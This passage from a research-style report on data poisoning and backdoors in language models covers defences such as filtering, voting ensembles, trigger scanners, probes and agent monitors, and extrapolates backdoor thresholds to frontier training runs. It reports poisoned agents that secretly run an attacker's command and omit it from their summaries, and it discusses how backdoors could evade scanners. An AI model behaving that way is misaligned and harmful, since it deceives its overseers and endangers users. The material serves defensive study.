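The rewriting model dropped odd strings and kept the meaning. In the third row, the harmful answers remained in 70% of documents, usually without the trigger meant to elicit them. A trigger made of ordinary words might remain more often. Rewriting also takes more compute than filtering, because the developer has to generate about as much text as the corpus contains.

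### Tracking where text comes from

A developer can also judge how much to trust a document by its source, without assessing the text. Graf and colleagues suggest separating visitors' comments from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing snapshots of a page to spot newly added comments.

Few pages have comments, and most of those require an account to post, so a developer who discarded pages with open comment forms would lose only about 0.8% of the crawl. Changes to website software could also help, since WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments.

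These measures work equally well however rare the poison is, but they only protect against routes the developer has thought of. An attacker can bypass them by publishing on their own website.

### A guarantee stated as a poison count

Some defences come with a proof that a fixed number of poisoned examples cannot change a model's answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this using the voting method behind the Lethal Dose Conjecture, in which k models each learn from a separate group of examples. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group by its content alone, so adding a poisoned example cannot move any others to a different group.

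If the winning answer leads by m votes, an attacker needs at least m/2 poisoned examples to change the result, because each example can change only one model's vote. For instance, if 800 of 1,000 models choose one answer and the rest choose another, the result is safe against about 300 poisoned examples. With k models, the guarantee can never exceed k/2 examples. It holds whatever the examples contain, and making a poisoned page longer doesn't help the attacker, because the whole page goes to one model.

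Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of added or deleted training examples that at least half of the test images could provably withstand.

| Images | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
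| Small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so the developer can train many models and get a strong guarantee. For the photographs, dividing the data further made each model so inaccurate that the guarantee became weaker. More efficient learning helps. When Wang and colleagues gave the models altered copies of their training images, the guarantee doubled for the photographs and tripled for the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

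To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer needs at least 500 models, even if all of them always agree. Dividing 30 trillion tokens among 500 models gives each one 60 billion, which is compute-optimal for a model with 3 billion parameters. A single model trained on the whole corpus could have 1.5 trillion parameters. Training the 500 small models would take only 1/500 as much computation as training the large one, and running them all would take about as much as running it. The main drawback is therefore lost capability, since a committee of small models would replace a much better single model.

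Running many models can take longer than this calculation suggests. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) replaced one image classifier with 16 narrower ones. Training time fell from 5.3 to 2.9 hours, but the time to classify 50,000 images rose from 13.6 to 77.9 seconds, partly because one layer shrank less than the others.

Both papers tested only image classifiers. Voting would probably give weaker guarantees for open-ended text, because several next words are often reasonable and the votes would split among them.

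The method may be more practical for fine-tuning. Levine and Feizi also tested a version that protects only against false labels. It trained all the models on the same unlabelled images and divided only the labels among them. With 1,000 models, the vote on the photographs was 89% accurate, and for half of the test images it withstood 392 false labels. A developer could similarly start every model from the same pretrained model and divide only the fine-tuning data among them. This would not protect against poisoned pretraining data, because any poison in the pretrained model would be shared by all the models that vote.

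### Scanning the finished model

Looking for a backdoor in the finished model avoids searching the corpus, so the work required depends on the size of the model instead of the number of documents. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations with different settings. Backdoored models often respond with examples they memorized during training, especially poisoned ones. The scanner then picks out recurring text fragments and scores them as possible triggers. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the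 scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The table shows the results for backdoors that make a model produce one fixed sentence.

| Model | Parameters | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
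| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoors, or 88%, and its detection rate did not fall as models got larger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also detected five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. Two earlier scanners did worse in every model family where the researchers could compare them, even though one was given the planted behaviour in advance.

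Finding the exact trigger is often unnecessary. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Partial triggers may work less often on pretraining backdoors, since continued clean training made the German backdoor more selective.

The scanner's reliance on memorized examples is a bigger problem for detecting pretraining backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning until the models stopped improving. In pretraining, a model may see each of 250 varied documents only once and learn the backdoor without memorizing any of them. The scanner's marker also comes from chat data, so it may not prompt the model to reproduce ordinary web text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a backdoor planted in pretraining, and they warn that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

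A scanner can be useful even when it doesn't find a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that found prompts similar in meaning to the trigger of a backdoored 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to decide what to try next.

Another approach is to watch a model's internal activity while it runs. Matsuoka cites simple classifiers, called probes, that ranked triggered behaviour above normal behaviour more than 99% of the time in controlled tests, but cautions that they may fail on other model families or on backdoors trained to evade them. A developer would also need a prompt that sets off the backdoor to find it with a probe before release.

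Randomly sampling a model's responses sometimes exposes a backdoor without the trigger. In *SilentCall*, a poisoned 4-billion-parameter agent performed the malicious action on 0.3% of ordinary requests when it always chose the most likely token. At a higher "temperature", which makes the choices more random, the rate rose to 1.28%. At that rate, 500 requests would have a more than 99% chance of revealing the action, provided the tester could recognise it as malicious.

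### Tracing an output back to the data

Training-data attribution starts from a suspicious output and estimates which training documents contributed to it. One simple method compares a document's gradient with the output's gradient. If the two point in the same direction, training on that document made the output more likely.

Calculating a gradient for every document takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus once, so a full search would take roughly as much as the original training run. Other methods look for training examples that produce unusual activity inside the model. They don't need a suspicious output to start from, but the model still has to process every document, which takes about a third as much computation as calculating the gradients.

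Attribution becomes much easier once the developer has a suspected trigger. Searching 30 billion documents for an exact string takes far less compute than running a large model on all of them, and a person could read a few hundred matches.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can also prevent a planted behaviour from doing harm without finding the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends running agents in an isolated environment, limiting them to necessary permissions and approved commands, and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These measures work whatever the trigger is, and the resources they require depend on how much people use the agent, not on the size of its training set.

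*SilentCall* tests an automatic monitor for agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A small classifier checked 10,007 commands before they ran. It caught every malicious one but flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. When a language model reviewed the most serious alarms in context, the false-alarm rate fell to 1.73% and the monitor still caught every malicious command. The average delay was about half a second. All the malicious commands were the same, so the perfect catch rate is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle others.

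A monitor has to examine the commands an agent runs, because the agent's summary of its work can leave them out. With standard settings, the poisoned agents never mentioned the malicious command in their replies. When shown the same command and its result, the original, unpoisoned model mentioned the command more than 90% of the time.

Monitoring commands doesn't help if the harm is in the text, such as a false medical claim or a biased recommendation.

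### Poison that looks harmless

Filters usually judge one document at a time, but some effects come only from a combination of documents. Clarke and colleagues' "homeopathic" poison, for example, had almost no effect until they mixed it with clean examples.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning data that made models more favourable to one subject when a prompt mentioned another. Even defences with very generous access had little effect, although the attack failed for some pairs of subjects. The paper also reports that success depended on the percentage of poison. Its evidence is that 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. But both mixtures were 40% poison, so the result would look the same if 2,000 poisoned examples were already more than enough. A better test would keep the number of poisoned examples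 fixed and change only the amount of clean data.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2025) showed that poison does not have to contain the behaviour it teaches. Graf and colleagues cite it as evidence that malicious behaviour can come from benign-looking pretraining data. The trigger doesn't have to appear in the corpus either. A filter that searches for the trigger or the planted behaviour would then find nothing, however well it catches other poison. Microsoft's scanner would also work poorly, because a model cannot reproduce a trigger that was never in its training examples. Limits on an agent's actions would still work.

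### The advantage of acting second

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. An attacker cannot adapt documents that are already published to a filter the developer builds later. The developer can rescan the same corpus with each new tool, and a trigger found in one model can help clean the training data for later models.

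This advantage is greatest against outsiders who can only publish text. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a backdoor harder to find by training it so that near-matches of its trigger don't activate it. This is easiest for someone who controls training, such as the publisher of a ready-made model. Someone who posts web pages can try to achieve the same effect through the text, but cannot check the result on the developer's model before release.

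The attacker's one lasting advantage is knowing what the planted behaviour is. Once the developer knows it too, a small amount of corrective training may weaken it, whereas removing the poisoned documents from pretraining means training the model again. Developers gain most by finding the backdoor before release, because after publishing a model's weights they can correct later versions but can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

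## What the measurements imply for frontier training runs

The largest public test of poisoned pretraining, by Souly and colleagues, used a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens. Several developers have trained on more than 50 times as much text, often with a different kind of model. Any estimate of how many poisoned documents would backdoor a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is therefore an extrapolation.

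### How far away the frontier is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists the size and training data of models whose weights anyone can download. Some of these models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token, so only some of their parameters are active at a time. In the table, figures in brackets count active parameters only. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The largest poisoning test used about 2 × 10²² operations.

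| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute compared with the largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest poisoning test | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 | 1 |
| Skywork-13B (2023) | 13 billion | 3.2 trillion | 245 | 12 times |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 248 | 380 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1,900 times |
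| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 670 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 22 (400) | 170 times |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 (484) | about 150 times |

Outsiders have to estimate the training compute and size of most closed models. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, took about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but labels the estimate speculative. Its range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ is 2,500 to 10,000 times the compute of the largest poisoning test. Thompson, who compiles estimates of model sizes, quotes the head of xAI as saying in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 has 6 trillion. The Grok-5 figure is about 460 times the parameter count of the largest poisoned model.

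The gap has probably widened since then. In February 2025, Epoch AI identified only one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. Newer poisoning experiments have not closed the gap. The largest model in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used only about an eighth as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter test.

### Carrying the result to 30 trillion tokens

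If the gibberish backdoor's threshold follows a power of the amount of data, the full set of pretraining runs puts the exponent below about 0.24. That limit relies on a model trained on only 10 tokens per parameter. In the runs at 20, the threshold rose at most 2.5-fold, from 100 documents to 250, while the data grew about 22-fold, so the exponent is at most

ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.3.

A training run on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, would use 115 times as much data as the largest test. The table shows the results of different assumptions.

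| Assumption about the threshold | Poisoned documents needed at 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Falls as fast as the measurements permit | about 25 |
| Stays flat | 100 to 250 |
| Rises as fast as the measurements permit | about 1,000 |
| Rises in proportion to the data, from 250 | about 29,000 |

The first row is included because the threshold could have been close to 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model and close to 100 in the largest. The last row uses the old assumption of a fixed poison rate, which the measurements contradict. Even 1,000 poisoned documents of the usual length would make up only one in 18 million training tokens.

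This calculation applies to one simple backdoor, measured before post-training, in models with 20 tokens per parameter. At 30 trillion tokens, that ratio implies a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, all active, and the table above contains no such model. The calculation also extrapolates over a 115-fold increase in data from evidence that covers only a 22-fold increase. For a behaviour such as running an attacker's command, which 250 documents failed to produce even in small agents, the calculation would have to start from a higher number of documents, which is not yet known.

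### More text for each parameter

Most of the listed models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor may stay flat at a fixed ratio of training data to parameters but still rise when that ratio does. Skywork-13B, for example, has as many parameters as the largest poisoned model but was trained on 12 times as much text. If extra clean data has no effect, 250 documents would still be enough to install the gibberish backdoor in a model like this. The backdoor would need up to about 870 if the number needed grows with the square root of the data at a fixed model size, which the experiments do not rule out.

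The general damage that Halder and colleagues measured also changed with training length, which is another reason to distrust any poisoning law fitted at a single ratio of tokens to parameters.

When comparing a mixture-of-experts model with the tested models, it isn't clear whether to count all its parameters or only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 is close to the tested 20 tokens per parameter if all its parameters count, but at about 20 times that ratio if only the active ones do. The smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 13 billion active parameters, as many as the largest poisoned model, but 284 billion in total. The larger one has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion.

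Which experts process the poisoned documents might also matter. If a trigger always activates the same few experts, they train on every poisoned document but only part of the clean text, and the backdoor could last longer. If the poisoned documents are spread across different experts, each expert trains on fewer of them. Both possibilities are guesses, because Souly and colleagues trained only dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token.

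### One poisoned document every 120 billion tokens

In the largest test, 250 poisoned documents were on average about 1 billion tokens apart. In a run on 30 trillion tokens, 250 would be 120 billion tokens apart on average, and even 1,000 would be 30 billion apart. If a model slowly forgets rare associations, it might lose most of the effect of one poisoned document before training on the next.

The one-weight model with forgetting gives a rough estimate of the possible effect. Suppose a backdoor needs the combined effect of 125 documents, about the number at which the 13-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish. The retention time is again the number of clean tokens after which 37% of a document's effect remains.

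| Retention time | Documents needed at 12 billion tokens | At 260 billion tokens | At 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens | about 130 | about 220 | about 19,000 |
| 2 trillion tokens | about 125 | about 135 | about 1,900 |
| 20 trillion tokens | about 125 | about 125 | about 240 |

All three rows fit the pretraining results, because every threshold in the two middle columns is between 100 and 250. But their thresholds at 30 trillion tokens differ almost 80-fold. The limit of about 1,000 documents therefore holds only if the threshold follows a power law, which it does not in this model.

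There is little direct evidence about such long gaps. Souly and colleagues followed the German backdoor after it had formed through several billion tokens of clean training, a small fraction of 120 billion. Banaei and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model kept about a fifth of an early document's peak effect after 40 to 50 billion tokens, but the learning rate was falling, so later training overwrote less. A frontier model may retain much more, since larger models forget less of what they memorize.

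The gap in tokens overstates the problem if forgetting depends on the number of training steps, because frontier developers can use larger batches. At Pythia's batch size of 2.1 million tokens, 120 billion tokens take about 57,000 steps. With batches 20 times larger, they take about 2,900. But each poisoned document would then make up a twentieth as much of its batch, so the model would probably learn less from it.

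### Data that developers repeat, discard or rewrite

All these calculations assume that the model sees each document once, but developers often repeat sources they consider good and use only part of the rest. Epoch AI's table lists 10.8 passes over the data for CodeT5+, a code model. If repeating a document works as well as adding a new one, about 25 documents would be enough for 250 exposures in that run. Skywork-13B trained on only 53% of its 6-trillion-token collection, so an attacker would need about 470 documents in the collection for 250 to reach the model.

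Mid-training could bring poisoned documents closer together. If 250 of them were in a final stage of 1 trillion tokens, the average gap between them would be 4 billion tokens instead of 120 billion. A low learning rate at that stage could cancel the attacker's advantage from this closer spacing.

Synthetic data, which is text written by a model, can also either reduce or increase exposure to poisoning. A developer who replaces web pages with rewritten versions removes most gibberish triggers but keeps many planted opinions. If the model that rewrites the pages has learned a planted opinion, it could repeat that opinion in thousands of new documents. The number of poisoned documents the attacker published would then no longer be a good estimate of the number the next model reads.

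Long reinforcement learning is the least tested of these changes. The agents that learned to run an attacker's command went through reinforcement learning on only 200 tasks, which left the backdoor largely intact. A much longer run makes many more updates, but these correct a backdoor directly only if its trigger appears in the training tasks. If it did appear, a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish would cause it to fail the task, so training would discourage that behavior.

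A poisoned base model could also affect more than one product. Thompson notes that xAI described Grok-4 as an upgrade through post-training and reinforcement learning, not a new pretraining run, so any poison in Grok-3's base model would have been in Grok-4's too.

### How official and industry bodies read the evidence

The most prominent official account of the 250-document result is in *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), an update to the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and its advisory panel is drawn from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. *Second Key Update* lists the result among its highlights and says some research showed that such attacks need few resources "regardless of model size". It also suggests that launching an attack could take far fewer resources than building and maintaining a robust defence. The highlight does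 not mention that the experiments tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and the experiments did not measure the resources needed for either attack or defence.

The full *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published three months later, is more cautious about tampering more broadly, which includes backdoors and hidden objectives that insiders might plant. It concludes that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. It also reports that some researchers expect that more capable models, once tampered with, could carry out more sophisticated behaviour and hide it better, while others believe that security measures will be enough to prevent this.

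Security researchers are similarly divided. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes poisoning web-scale training data as theoretically feasible and increasingly practical. It recommends tracking where data comes from, filtering it better and continually monitoring models' outputs. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), takes the 250-document result as evidence that more data does not dilute poison. Banerjee and Aarne, however, regard pretraining poisoning as a "spray and pray" attack with an uncertain outcome. They worry that companies aware of this attack may underrate the risk from insiders with access to post-training.

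Matsuoka grades evidence by whether it comes from a controlled experiment, a released system, a confirmed incident or conjecture, and warns against presenting controlled experiments as proof that any released model is compromised. By this grading, all the pretraining experiments are controlled experiments. In sources up to 5 August 2026, he found no public case of the full scenario he studied, in which a hidden behaviour spreads through many AI agents and a later signal makes them destructive.

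Data poisoning gets little attention in developers' published safety plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The risks it lists for them include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not poisoned training data. The summaries are short, however, and a company's security rules may still cover its training data.

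### Does the risk rise with scale?

Evidence supports the argument that poisoning becomes a greater risk as models scale. The number of poisoned documents needed for the simplest backdoor stayed nearly flat over the tested range. The agent backdoor worked better in larger models, and the paper describing it warns that further scaling may make frontier models more vulnerable. A backdoor in a more capable agent could also do more damage.

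The sceptical argument is strongest where the tests differ most from current practice. Nobody has measured retention over 120 billion tokens, poisoned the pretraining of a large mixture-of-experts model or followed a backdoor through months of post-training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the main experiment, also notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or bypass its safety training than ones that make it produce gibberish.

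Uncertainty about the exact number gives developers little comfort, however. Suppose the old fixed-rate assumption were right and a gibberish backdoor needed 29,000 documents in a training set of 30 trillion tokens. If 3.8% of crawled pages reached the training set, as in the Olmo 3 corpus, an attacker would need about 760,000 pages in the crawl. That would be a serious obstacle for one person with a blog, but a much smaller one for a state or a company that can publish text automatically. The size of the training set alone is therefore weak protection against a determined attacker, although filters, post-training and the difficulty of planting a useful behaviour may still stop the attack.

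### A test inside a frontier run

No developer appears to have published a controlled poisoning test at frontier scale. System cards, the documents in which developers describe how they trained and tested a new model, would be a natural place to report one.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues proposed that developers test this by planting harmless backdoors in their own training runs, which would take little extra compute. A developer could plant nine backdoors, each with a different trigger, using 125, 250, 500 and so on up to 32,000 documents. These total about 64,000 documents, or 107 million tokens, which is 0.0004% of a 30-trillion-token run. If every backdoor with at least 250 documents worked, that would support a flat threshold. If only those with 16,000 or 32,000 worked, that would point to strong forgetting or a fixed rate. Using three triggers at each count would show how much the outcome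 varies by chance, although all of them would share a single training run.

The harder problem is that the developer would be putting known backdoors into a valuable model. The planted behaviours would have to be harmless even if the triggers leaked, and the developer would need to check that the backdoors didn't affect each other or the model's ordinary answers.
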